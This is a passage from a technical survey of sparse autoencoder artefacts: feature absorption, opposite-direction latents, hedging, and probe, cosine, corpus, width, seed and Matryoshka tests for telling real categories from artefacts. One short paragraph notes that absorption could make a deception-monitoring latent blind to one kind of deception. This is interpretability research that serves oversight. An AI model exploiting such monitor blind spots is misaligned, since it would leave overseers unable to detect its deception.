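A defender of sparse autoencoders can reply that absorption is not a failure, because sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct accurately from few latents, and absorption gives the same reconstruction from fewer. Karvonen and colleagues themselves point out that firing both latents is redundant, because the child implies the parent. Chanin and colleagues call absorption an optimal strategy for minimizing the L1 loss. Absorption also loses no information, since the parent is present whenever its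 own latent or any absorbing child's latent fires.

The reply holds for the code and for any use that treats the dictionary as a whole. Absorption does not harm compression of activation vectors. A classifier trained on all the latents can learn to treat the child latents as evidence for the parent feature, if it is given enough labelled examples of each. The "short" latent also remains a good detector of the word "short".

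Recovering the parent feature requires knowing which child latents absorbed it, and the dictionary does not identify them. Adding latents one at a time is a slow way to find them. For the letter L, the second main latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent raised it by less than 0.01, as one would expect if each recovers only a few missing words.

Absorption does the most harm when a single latent is used as a detector. Chanin and colleagues give the example of monitoring a model for bias or deception. A deception latent that caught 95% of a mixed set of test cases would seem reliable, but absorption could make it silent on every instance of one specific kind of deception that has its own latent.

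Absorption may also make edits to a model less reliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to make Gemma name a different first letter by setting the original letter's latent to zero and raising the latent for another letter. The edit completely changed the answer for some words and had no effect on others, and it worked better with dictionaries of 16,000 latents than with those of 65,000. Absorption would produce both patterns, because zeroing the "starts with S" latent doesn't remove the first-letter information carried by a "short" latent, and wider dictionaries show more absorption. The researchers did not test this explanation. Absorption also makes it harder to trace how a model computes an answer, because a step that depends on the first letter may involve one general latent and dozens of latents for individual words.

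Absorption distorts counts of which latents fire together more than it affects any of these uses. A detector that misses a few cases is still mostly right about its feature, but full absorption turns the positive correlation between parent and child into a negative one. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch absorption leaves between encoder and decoder might reveal which features form a hierarchy. If so, exclusion between two latents would be a clue that their features are nested.

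## Exclusive latents that point in opposite directions

Two latents that never fire together can have decoder directions at any angle. Most pairs in a large dictionary are close to perpendicular, but some have a cosine close to −1, so the two latents push the reconstruction in opposite directions along one line. This geometry can arise in two different ways, so an opposite pair does not necessarily represent a contrast in meaning, such as past and present tense. A network that is short of dimensions may store two unrelated features at opposite ends of one axis. Or the network may store a single quantity that can be high or low, which the autoencoder has to split between two latents because a latent's value cannot be negative.

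### Two unrelated features on one axis

The idea that networks store unrelated features in opposite directions comes from Elhage and colleagues' experiments on tiny networks. In one experiment, the networks had two dimensions to represent four features. The features formed two pairs, and the members of a pair never occurred together. The trained networks represented the members of each pair in opposite directions along one axis. When the members of a pair tended to occur together instead, the networks represented them at right angles.

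These networks compress the features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and read them back out as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The simplest case has a single dimension, with feature 1 stored as +1, feature 2 as −1, and b set to zero:

| Strength of feature 1 | Strength of feature 2 | Stored number | Readout of feature 1 | Readout of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
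| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one of two features that point in opposite directions is present, the readout of the other is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The arrangement fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If they never occur together, one dimension can represent both without error. The argument doesn't depend on what the features mean, so "Tuesday" and "kidney" would make as good a pair as "hot" and "cold".

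Features can point in opposite directions without being exclusive, as long as they are rare. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a network of this kind to store 32 independent features in eight dimensions, with each feature absent from 95% of inputs. The network kept 22, and several formed opposite pairs with cosine similarities below −0.999, even though any two features occurred together on 0.25% of inputs.

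Bal then trained a TopK autoencoder with 128 latents on this network and matched each feature to the latent with the largest absolute cosine. One latent was the best match for both members of an opposite pair, features 1 and 8. It fired every time feature 1 appeared alone, but it never fired in 500 inputs with feature 8 alone, even though its absolute cosine with feature 8 was 0.9997. Setting the latent to zero strongly and specifically lowered the network's output for feature 1 and did not change the output for feature 8.

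The latent's direction is still causally connected to feature 8. When Bal pushed the activation along the negative of that direction, the output for feature 8 rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. So although the latent is useless for detecting feature 8, its direction works well for changing it. Bal found the same pattern in all five opposite pairs across two autoencoders, though they came from a single training run.

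Other latents must also represent feature 8. Missing it entirely would add roughly 0.017 to the average squared error (5% of inputs times an average squared strength of one third), but the total error of autoencoders with this setting was about 0.011. The most likely candidate is a latent that points the opposite way with a slightly lower cosine. The audit would not reveal such a latent because it kept only the best match for each feature. If this latent exists, the dictionary contains an ordinary opposite pair of latents for two unrelated features.

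### One quantity cut in two

An autoencoder can also learn a pair of opposite latents for a single quantity. Dorrell explains such pairs with an exactly solvable model in which the data vary along one line. When the L1 penalty is small, the decoder's offset settles at the geometric median of the data, which on a line is the ordinary median. Latents can point in either direction along the line from the offset, and on each token their values add up to the token's distance from it.

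Suppose a quantity is zero on 70% of tokens and spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the rest. The median is zero, so the offset stays at zero and one latent covers everything above it. If the quantity is instead zero on only 30% of tokens, the median rises to about 0.29. With the offset there, one latent covers the higher values and another, pointing in the opposite direction, covers the lower ones. The sum of latent values then averages 0.29 per token, compared with 0.35 for a single latent with the offset at zero. So a graded quantity gets one latent if it is active less than half the time and two if it is active more often.

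The two latents in the second case never fire together, and each fires on about half of all tokens. One of them fires on every token where the quantity is absent, so a researcher could easily mistake it for a separate feature. A quantity with only two possible values needs just one latent in either case, which fires for the rarer value.

### Dense pairs in Gemma 2

Real dictionaries contain many pairs like this. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which they call dense. Their main subjects were Google's public JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents per layer. For each latent, they looked for the partner that gave the highest value of

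cos(encoder rows) × cos(decoder directions)

This score approaches 1 when both cosines approach −1. Near-duplicate latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers found none. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, which requires both cosines to be below −0.9. TopK autoencoders and GPT-2 showed the same trend.

Two latents are mutually exclusive if their encoder rows point in opposite directions and their cutoffs are both positive. Suppose latent A has row u and fires when u · x is above t₁, while latent B has row −u and fires when u · x is below −t₂. No vector x can activate both. This follows from the weights, so it holds for any text. Dense latents fire so often that the exclusion also makes their phi coefficient strongly negative. For two exclusive latents that each fire on 40% of tokens, it is −0.67.

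Dense latents could still be an accident of training, so Sun and colleagues removed the subspace they span from the activations at layer 25 and trained new autoencoders on what was left. These had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new autoencoders still had dense latents. This is good evidence that the network's activations contain dense signals along these lines. It doesn't show whether each line holds one quantity or two features, because removing the line would eliminate the dense latents in either case.

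Many of the lines seem to each represent a single quantity, judging by what they respond to. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. The combined activation of one pair at layer 25 correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Removing the information along one latent of that pair changed the entropy far more than removing the information along a random latent. Distance and entropy are matters of degree, so the exclusive latents at their two ends are not values of a categorical variable.

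A pair at layer 2 comes closer to separating words by category. One latent fires on words that carry a lot of meaning, and the other on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". Sun and colleagues could predict the firing of many dense latents in early layers fairly well from whether a word was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb (an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

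Pairs in the middle layers are stranger because the topics they separate can change from one text to the next. In one text, a layer 12 latent fired on facts about a casino and the opposite latent fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents fired on healthcare and on a press conference. To test whether the model uses the axis between these latents, the researchers pushed the activation towards one latent or the other while Gemma continued a text. A language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For several pairs, steering reliably moved the continuation towards the topic the chosen latent had marked earlier in the same text. The judge rated 53% to 80% of cases unclear when its examples came from other texts, compared with 2% to 5% when they came from the same text.

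Sun and colleagues suggest that such a line may encode which of two current topics is active. If so, the two latents would represent real alternatives, but these would change from text to text, so no fixed label would fit either latent. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the line could encode some general property that is hard to describe. More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained.

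### Latents that can go negative

If a quantity gets two latents only because latents cannot be negative, a dictionary with signed latents should need just one. Sun and colleagues tested only non-negative designs, so they did not check whether the dense pairs in Gemma 2 would merge. Two signed designs exist. AbsTopK keeps the k values that are largest in absolute size, whether positive or negative. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the fixed k with two learned thresholds for each latent, based on a score p:

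- If p is above the upper threshold, the latent's value is positive.
- If p is below the lower threshold, the value is negative.
- If p is between them, the value is zero.

Both signs use the same decoder direction. The design is "gated" because one calculation decides whether a latent fires and another sets how strongly. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first calculation, so it does not shrink the latents' values. Without an extra reconstruction term to train the first calculation, 98% of the latents died.

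If a share p of features came in opposite pairs, signed latents would reduce the necessary width by a fraction p/2. Wieciech and colleagues compared signed dictionaries of 16,384 latents with non-negative gated ones of 32,768, at three places in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, the signed dictionaries explained a share of variance within about 0.02 of the larger ones', and in some places a higher share. Their share of dead latents was 35 to 82 percentage points lower. Between 4% and 77% of the signed latents fired often enough with both signs to measure, depending on the place and the width.

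Wieciech and colleagues then checked whether the two sides of a latent have opposite meanings. They drew 150 signed latents and showed two language-model judges 12 passages for each side, without saying which side was positive. The judges had to say whether the two sides were opposites, belonged to the same domain without being opposites, were unrelated, or were impossible to classify. The shares of each kind of pair that they called unrelated were:

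| What the judges compared | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Two sides of a sign-aware latent | 64% |
| Two sides of an AbsTopK latent | 59% |
| Two non-negative gated latents with nearly opposite directions | 63% |
| Sides of two different latents, paired at random | 65% |

The judges agreed that a latent's two sides were opposites for only 2 of 135 sign-aware latents (1.5%). One of the clear cases contrasted concrete, countable plural nouns with abstract ones.

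When the judges compared two sets of passages from the same side of one latent, they recognized a relation only 75% of the time. They could interpret both sides, at least partly, for only 36% of the latents, or about 54, but 2 out of 54 is still less than 4%. The evidence for opposite pairs of non-negative latents is weaker because it covers only 30 pairs, but it supports the same conclusion, that an opposite direction is a poor reason to expect an opposite meaning.

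The reconstruction error from putting two features into one signed latent helps to explain why. If two equally common features never occur together, and their directions have length one and a cosine c of zero or less, the best single direction loses a share (1 + c)/2 of their energy (average squared length). This share is zero for exact opposites, a quarter at a cosine of −0.5 and a half for perpendicular features. Training therefore favours pairing features that are exclusive and point in roughly opposite directions, whatever they mean. Wieciech and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the training incentive.

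They also tested the effect of the two sides on the model's output. For each of 146 latents, they set its value to a range of typical negative and positive levels and recorded how the probabilities of all possible next tokens changed. Their score is 1 if the strongest negative and strongest positive settings have exactly opposite effects, and −1 if they have the same effect:

| Intervention | Score |
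|---|---|
| Sign-aware latent, pushed both ways | 0.83 on average |
| Random direction, pushed both ways by the same amount | −0.35 to −0.49 |
| Two nearly opposite gated latents, each raised in turn | −0.38 to −0.71 |

Pushing a signed latent in opposite directions therefore has opposite effects on the output, while pushing either way along a random direction mostly damages it in similar ways. This is compatible with the blinded audit, because opposite effects don't require opposite meanings. If two unrelated features share an axis, moving towards one end strengthens one feature and weakens the other.

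The poor result for pairs of gated latents may not carry over to the pairs that Sun and colleagues found, which were much closer to exact opposites. If the decoder directions in a gated pair were exact opposites, raising one latent would be the same edit as pushing a signed latent negative, and the scores should match. They didn't, so the gated pairs were probably only roughly opposite.

In a signed dictionary, a search for pairs of latents with zero overlap can also miss exclusive features, because two such features may share one latent with opposite signs. A researcher has to count that latent's positive and negative activations separately to recover them.

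### Hedging: traces of a rival without a latent

Decoder directions can also acquire a weaker negative component of another feature when a dictionary has too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) use "hedging" to mean the mixing of correlated or anti-correlated features into one latent. They trained an autoencoder with a single latent on artificial vectors made from two perpendicular features, each with strength 1 when present. Feature 1 occurred on 25% of inputs. Feature 2 occurred on 10% of the inputs with feature 1 and on 20% of those without it. The latent's encoder row and decoder direction both contained feature 1 and a negative component of feature 2.

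The reason lies in the reconstruction error. Suppose the latent fires exactly when feature 1 is present. When it is silent, the autoencoder can output only its offset, and the best offset contains the average amount of feature 2 on those inputs, which is 0.2. When the latent fires, the average amount of feature 2 is only 0.1. The latent can therefore reduce the error by subtracting 0.1 of feature 2 whenever it fires. In general, the amount it adds is

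share of inputs with feature 2 when the latent fires − share with feature 2 when it is silent

The result is zero for independent features and negative for anti-correlated ones. It is +0.2 for a child feature that occurs on 20% of its parent's inputs and never without the parent. In that case, Chanin and colleagues found that the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, close to the estimate.

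A stronger sparsity penalty did not remove the negative component from the latent's decoder direction, because that component does not make the latent fire more often. Adding a second latent did remove it, because each feature then had its own latent. Feature absorption, by contrast, gets worse as dictionaries grow and does not change the parent latent's decoder direction.

Hedging makes the cosines within an exclusive group hard to interpret. Suppose that a network stores five languages as perpendicular directions of equal length, that each occurs on 20% of tokens, and that exactly one is present on every token. If a dictionary has latents for only some of them, and each fires exactly on its own language, the offset that minimizes the error is the average of the missing languages. Each latent adds its own language and subtracts that average:

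| Languages with a latent | Cosine between two latents | Cosine between a latent and a missing language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | −0.22 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.41 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.71 |
| 5 | −0.25 | – |

The last row uses the simplex arrangement described earlier, in which the offset holds the average of all five languages. Every row uses the same network, with perpendicular language directions, but the cosine between the French and German latents rises to 0.5 and then drops to −0.25, depending only on how many languages have latents. When the cosine is positive, the two latents share only the languages that the dictionary left out. A positive cosine between latents that never fire together therefore doesn't necessarily mean that their features share a common part, such as "animal" for mammals and birds.

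Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging by training sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, adding 64 latents to each, and continuing training. They measured how far the decoder directions of the old latents moved along those of the new ones, beyond what random directions would give. They also continued training copies without the extra latents to control for ordinary drift. The movement was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536, the widest they tried.

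In one case, a single added latent came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use. This is the positive hedging expected between a general feature and a special case. The overall measure does not separate positive from negative changes, so it does not show how often latents contain a negative component of a mutually exclusive feature.

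The formula implies that a single rare feature has almost no effect on the latent for a feature it never occurs with. If feature 2 occurs on 0.1% of tokens and never with feature 1, the latent for feature 1 subtracts only about 0.001 of feature 2's direction. That is far smaller than the typical cosine between random directions, and too small to detect. The distortion matters for variables whose values are common, such as language or part of speech, especially in narrow dictionaries.

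## Tests that tell a real category from an artefact

Two latents that never fire together may stand for real alternatives, but absorption, splitting and opposite directions also produce exclusive pairs. Four kinds of evidence help to separate these causes: a probe for the concept, the angle between the decoder directions, text of a different kind, and a different dictionary. We can try them on four pairs:

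- a latent for French and one for German
- the "starts with S" latent from Gemma 2 2B and the latent for the word "short"
- the latents for digits and for letters in base64 text, from the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied
- the opposite pair at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B that follows the entropy of the model's predictions

The tests are worth running only on pairs whose overlap is far below the chance rate in a large enough sample.

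### A probe for the concept whose latent is silent

A latent can be silent because its concept is absent, or because another latent already supplies that concept to the reconstruction. A linear probe can distinguish these cases because it works on the activation vector and does not depend on the dictionary. For two latents A and B, the steps are:

1. Label tokens for A's concept using a source outside the dictionary, such as spelling or the known language of a document.
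2. Set aside every token on which B fires, and train the probe on the rest.
3. Apply the probe to tokens on which B fires and A does not.
4. Compare these scores with the scores of new tokens that have A's concept and new tokens that lack it.
5. Repeat with A and B swapped.

The labels have to come from a source other than A because A may fail to fire on more than one S word. If A's firing supplied the labels, they would mark every other S word with its own latent as not starting with S. Step 2 matters because a probe trained with "short" among its S words could score it correctly by learning the direction for "short" itself.

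A probe for "starts with S" should score "short" as high as other S words, because Chanin and colleagues found that the "short" latent supplies about as much of the S direction as the general latent does elsewhere. A probe for "short" should give other S words a low score. This asymmetry identifies the parent, since the parent's concept is present on the child's tokens but the child's concept is usually absent on the parent's.

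A high score shows that the activation vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it there. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention, such as zeroing the "short" latent.

French and German can produce a misleading result if the network stores them with a shared part. Suppose that French is c + f and German is c + g, where c, f and g are perpendicular directions of length one, and c means roughly "text in a European language". Take a simple probe that scores a vector along the difference between the average positive and the average negative example, with its threshold halfway between the two. How it scores German depends on the negative examples:

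| Negative examples | Score of French | Score of the negatives | Threshold | Score of German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of numbers, with none of these directions | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four other European languages, each c plus a part of its own | 1 | −0.25 | 0.375 | 0 |

If the only negatives are tables of numbers, German scores exactly at the threshold, and a little noise would make it look as if the German latent had absorbed French. With other languages as negatives, the part that French and German share cancels, and German scores well below the threshold. Absorption should give the full score, so a score halfway between present and absent is a sign of a shared part.

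The base64 pair, with one latent for digits and one for letters, has the same structure. A probe that separates base64 digits from ordinary prose will give base64 letters an intermediate score, because they are also base64. A probe for any base64 text is more useful here. It should give the full score on both latents' tokens. If the dictionary has no latent that fires on both sets of tokens, it has split the broader concept.

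For the opposite pair, a probe for either latent's concept should score the other latent's tokens lower than tokens where neither fires, because the other latent's tokens lie at the far end of the axis. The probe cannot distinguish one graded quantity from two unrelated features at opposite ends of an axis, because the scores would be the same in both cases.

### The angle between decoder directions

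Comparing decoder directions takes no text at all, only the weights. Let u be a parent's direction and v and w the directions of two of its children, all perpendicular and of length one. If the features are equally strong, the ideal cosines are:

| Relation between the latents | Their directions | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and a child that absorbed it | u and (u + v)/√2 | 0.71 |
| Two children that both absorbed the parent | (u + v)/√2 and (u + w)/√2 | 0.5 |
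| Two fine splits of one feature | u and almost u | Near 1 |
| Opposite pair | u and −u | −1 |
| Two independent values | v and w | 0 |

The cosine similarity between decoder directions for independent alternatives becomes slightly negative when the group is complete and the decoder's offset holds the average of all its values. For n equally common values, it is −1/(n − 1).

These ideals depend heavily on the assumption of equal strength. If a child is r times as strong as its parent, the cosine between the parent's latent and the absorbing child's is 1/√(1 + r²), and the cosine between two such children is the square of that:

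| Strength of the child relative to the parent | Parent and absorbing child | Two absorbing children |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The "short" latent belongs in the last row because its cosine with the S probe is 0.12. A search for pairs near 0.71 would miss it, and a search with a much lower cutoff would return many unrelated pairs. *SynthSAEBench* places 16,384 nearly random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, and the cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15 in absolute value. A cosine of 0.12 is therefore informative about a pair chosen in advance, but too small to identify that pair in a search of a whole dictionary.

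A cosine of 0.5 is ambiguous for another reason. French and German, stored as c + f and c + g, have the same cosine as two child latents that absorbed their parent, because each vector in both pairs is a shared direction plus a separate one. If the dictionary is too narrow, hedging can also produce a cosine of 0.5 between the latents of languages whose directions are perpendicular.

The cosine similarity between two latents' decoder directions does not determine whether they fire together, even when it is 1 or 0. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, while the autoencoder reconstructs its input exactly. The first case is pure splitting, where one feature has two latents that each cover different inputs.

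They also define a causal similarity, which removes each latent's contribution on the same input and compares the changes in the model's output. This similarity is always zero for an exclusive pair, even if both latents have the same effect on the output, because at most one of them contributes on any input. To compare the effects of exclusive latents, a researcher has to add each latent's direction separately to the same activation vectors, whether or not the latents fire there.

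The encoder offers a better clue to absorption than the decoder alone. In the ideal case, absorption adds a negative component to the parent's encoder row that makes the row perpendicular to the child's decoder direction, while the parent's and child's decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71. Absorption therefore changes the encoder and decoder differently, whereas hedging changes both in the same way, and Chanin and colleagues use this difference to tell the two apart in toy models. In a real dictionary, encoder rows also differ from decoder directions because they cancel interference from other features, so a mismatch is only a reason to run the probe.

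For pairs near −1, firing rates help to show whether the latents are two halves of one quantity or two separate features on one axis. In Dorrell's one-dimensional model, a quantity that is active less than half the time needs only one latent. An opposite pair whose latents each fire on 0.1% of tokens is therefore more likely to be two rare features than one split quantity. The dense pairs in Gemma 2 fit the single-quantity explanation better.

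### Text of a different kind

Two latents may exclude each other only because their concepts rarely appear together in the sample. Dorrell has the clearest example, from applying the optimality condition described earlier to text unlike the autoencoder's training data. The same layer 8 autoencoder for GPT-2 small had been trained on mostly English text. Dorrell ran it on several other sources and looked for strict nesting, where a frequently firing latent fires only when another one does.

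As on OpenWebText, no pair failed on C4 (another collection of web text), English Wikipedia or the Pile (a mixed collection). Some pairs failed on French and German Wikipedia and on code. In one French example, the parent was a latent for foreign words and the child was a latent for "as" and "like". On English text, the parent responds to French words and names, such as "résumé" or "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia, it fires so widely that it is active whenever the "as/like" latent is.

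Dorrell then looked up the failing latents in about 130,000 tokens of OpenWebText. The children almost always fired without their parents. One did so on 2,115 of its 2,129 firings, and another on all 626. From these counts alone, a researcher might conclude that foreign words and English grammar words are alternative values of some variable, but French text shows that the latents are not mutually exclusive.

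The English counts are weaker evidence of exclusion than they look. The latents overlap on 14 of 2,129 firings, or 0.7%, which is what chance predicts if the parent fires on 0.7% of English tokens. So the latents may be independent on English text, and comparing the overlap with the chance rate would have raised this possibility before any test on French text.

Nesting on French text is not evidence of a hierarchy in the network either, because "as" is not a kind of foreign word. Dorrell's explanation is that one latent saturates on unfamiliar text and others then fire only within that text. The Python example is stranger because the parent responds to stray spaces in prose and indentation in code, while the child responds to indentation in code and to islands and beaches in ordinary text.

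Unfamiliar input can also change the overlap because the autoencoder no longer works properly. Dorrell ran the same OpenWebText tokens through GPT-2 but applied the layer 8 autoencoder to other layers. Twenty-two pairs became nested at layer 6, and 18 of them shared a single parent. This parent fires on 6% to 38% of the first 40 tokens of a passage at layer 8, but on all of them at layer 6. The autoencoder left 47% of the variance unexplained at layer 6, compared with 14% at layer 8. Anyone who changes the corpus should therefore report the unexplained variance alongside the overlap, and prefer new mixtures of familiar text to text that the autoencoder never saw in training.

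Testing French and German latents requires text that mixes the two languages and an autoencoder trained on both. The expected overlap must be calculated from the firing rates in the mixed text. If the latents still exclude each other on French words in German sentences, they behave like alternatives. If they often fire together, they excluded each other on ordinary text because most passages are in one language. The code-switching results of Deng and colleagues suggest something in between, since the context lowered the activations of the other language's latents without necessarily silencing them.

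The other three pairs should pass this test on almost any text, but for reasons unrelated to categories. The word "short" starts with S in every corpus, so the absorbing latent can always replace the general one. A base64 token made of digits contains no letters. Two latents with exactly opposite encoder rows and positive cutoffs can never fire together. Changing the corpus can therefore expose exclusion that comes from the choice of text, but a pair that stays exclusive is not necessarily a category.

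### A wider or narrower dictionary

An exclusive pair that comes from absorption or splitting should look different in a dictionary of another width. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) follows latents across dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 latents for a four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. The 300-latent dictionary had a latent for female words, which fired on "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the 1,000-latent dictionary, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent for that name fired instead.

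The same comparison should work for "starts with S". In a dictionary too narrow to have a latent for "short", the "starts with S" latent should fire on that word. In the narrowest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, a single latent covered both base64 digits and base64 letters.

Matching latents across widths requires some care. Suvorikova and colleagues work out what splitting and absorption should look like in idealised models, using a similarity between the activations of two latents on the same text:

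similarity = mean(hⱼhₖ) / √(mean(hⱼ²) × mean(hₖ²))

Here hⱼ is the value of a latent in one dictionary and hₖ is the value of a latent in the other. If a broad latent splits cleanly, its similarity with each piece is the square root of that piece's share of the broad latent's energy, meaning its average squared value. For example, if digits account for 20% of the base64 latent's energy, letters for 50% and encoded ordinary characters for 30%, the similarities are 0.45, 0.71 and 0.55. No single piece looks like a close match, even though the squares of the similarities add up to 1.

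Absorption gives a different pattern. Suppose one dictionary has a general latent that fires everywhere it should, while another has a general latent that misses some tokens, on which an absorbing latent fires instead. If the missing tokens carry 5% of the energy, the similarity between the two general latents is √0.95, or 0.97, so they look almost identical. The absorbing latent has a similarity of only √0.05, or 0.22, with the intact general latent, and a researcher who keeps only the best match for each latent would miss this link. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this by dividing each latent's energy among several counterparts. In their absorption model, the absorbing latent receives all the energy of the specific latent and part of the energy of the general one. These patterns are exact only for the few latents in the model, because in a full dictionary every latent competes for the same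 counterparts.

*MetaSAEs* uses a similar test for splitting. A latent that combines several things should often fire together with several distinct latents in a dictionary that separates them, while a latent that has only become narrower would not. The paper's case studies found latents firing together with several distinct latents in this way.

Varying the dictionary's width cannot settle whether the French and German latents reflect a real category. The two latents may persist across many widths, which would fit a real category, but a very narrow dictionary might have a single latent for both languages. That merger would show that the two latents share something, but their split in a wider dictionary may still match a distinction the network makes.

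### Another random seed

Retraining the same autoencoder from different random starting weights gives results that are hard to interpret as a test for artefacts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched latents between the two autoencoders in each pair to maximise average cosine similarity, once using encoder rows and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

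Only 42% of latents were shared between dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30% between dictionaries of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Wider dictionaries shared fewer latents, and longer training increased the proportion shared. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

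If latents reappeared independently at the rate found for Llama, both members of a pair would reappear 9% of the time, and all members of a group of five 0.2% of the time. Reappearance isn't actually independent, since the latents that fire most often are the most likely to reappear. Still, the failure of a whole exclusive group to reappear is weak evidence against the group being a real category. Many of the latents that didn't reappear had clear meanings, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

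An exclusive pair that reappears in every training run is only weak evidence of a real category, because it could also be a stable artefact. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the starting weights, so a "starts with S" latent should miss some S-words in every run, although which words it misses may differ. A difference in the missed words between runs would point to absorption.

Public dictionaries may not provide independent runs. Google's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed.

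### How Matryoshka training protects general latents

Matryoshka autoencoders change the loss to discourage absorption. Bussmann and colleagues order the latents and choose a series of sizes, for example 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The loss adds up the errors from reconstructing the activation vector with only the first 128 latents, only the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary, so each of these sets learns to reconstruct the vector by itself.

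Take the parent u and child v again, each of strength 1, with the parent's latent in the innermost level and the child's only in the outermost. On a token with both features, the squared errors are:

| | Error of a level without the child's latent | Error of the full dictionary | Latents firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both latents fire | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The child's latent has absorbed the parent | 2 | 0 | 1 |

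An ordinary autoencoder's loss includes only the full dictionary's reconstruction error, which is zero whether one latent fires or two, so firing one improves sparsity without adding error. In the Matryoshka loss, every level that contains the parent's latent but not the child's adds an extra error of 1 when the parent's latent does not fire. With the five sizes above, this happens at four levels.

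The protection depends on the parent and child being in different levels. If both lie between positions 8,193 and 32,768, no inner level contains either, and the incentive to absorb is unchanged. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the level sizes at random for each batch, which would sometimes place a boundary between any two latents.

In a toy model with a tree of features in 20 dimensions, the standard autoencoder's latent for a parent feature stopped firing when the parent's child features were present. The Matryoshka autoencoder learned latents that matched the true features, and the parent's latent kept firing. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 latents firing per token, Bussmann and colleagues report much less absorption and somewhat worse reconstruction with Matryoshka training. The SAEBench results described earlier are consistent with this, but the first-letter results in GPT-2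 are not. So Matryoshka training usually reduces absorption but does not rule it out.

Applied to the four pairs, it should have these effects:

- The general S latent should fire on "short" along with the specific latent, so the pair would no longer be exclusive.
- A general base64 latent may reappear. Digits and letters would still exclude each other, but they would now have a visible parent.
- French and German should stay exclusive, and so should the opposite pair, because the latents still can't be negative.

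If a pair stops being exclusive under Matryoshka training and the general latent now fires on the specific latent's tokens, that is strong evidence of absorption. If the pair stays exclusive, absorption is less likely, but the other explanations remain possible.

#### What it costs

Matryoshka training worsens reconstruction and modestly increases training time. It also increases hedging, because each inner level is in effect a narrow autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues showed the trade-off between absorption and hedging using a parent feature active on 25% of inputs and three child features, each active on 15% of the parent's inputs. The inner level had one latent, and a weight β set how much that level's error counted. With β at zero, the parent latent's encoder row had negative components along the child features, as in absorption. When only the inner level's error could shape the parent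 latent, these components were positive, as in hedging. At β = 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled.

They then trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with ten random seeds for each setting. In one setting, each level had 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the innermost had a weight of about 0.32. This setting did better on probing and splitting than equal weights or an ordinary autoencoder, and it still did well on absorption. They don't expect any single set of weights to remove both problems for every feature.

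Hedging especially affects the angle test. The early latents of a Matryoshka dictionary are the most likely to represent common categories, but also the most likely to contain traces of features that have no latent at their level. The cosines between these latents are therefore a poor guide to how the network arranges the categories.

The latents also vary between runs. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to find a stable core of latents in Gemma 2 2B. After each training run, they estimated how much each early latent contributed to the model's next-token prediction and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the total. They copied that set's encoder rows into the next run and froze them. After seven runs of a dictionary with about 65,000 latents, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. New dictionaries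 built around this core did better on several SAEBench tests. But because the encoder rows were copied from run to run, survival shows that a latent stayed useful, not that training found it again independently.

### Exclusive features with known answers

These tests would be easier to trust if someone had measured their error rates on data where the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* provides most of what is needed to do that. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 trees in which every parent has four children, down to three levels below the root. Siblings are mutually exclusive because the generator keeps one at random when several would occur at once.

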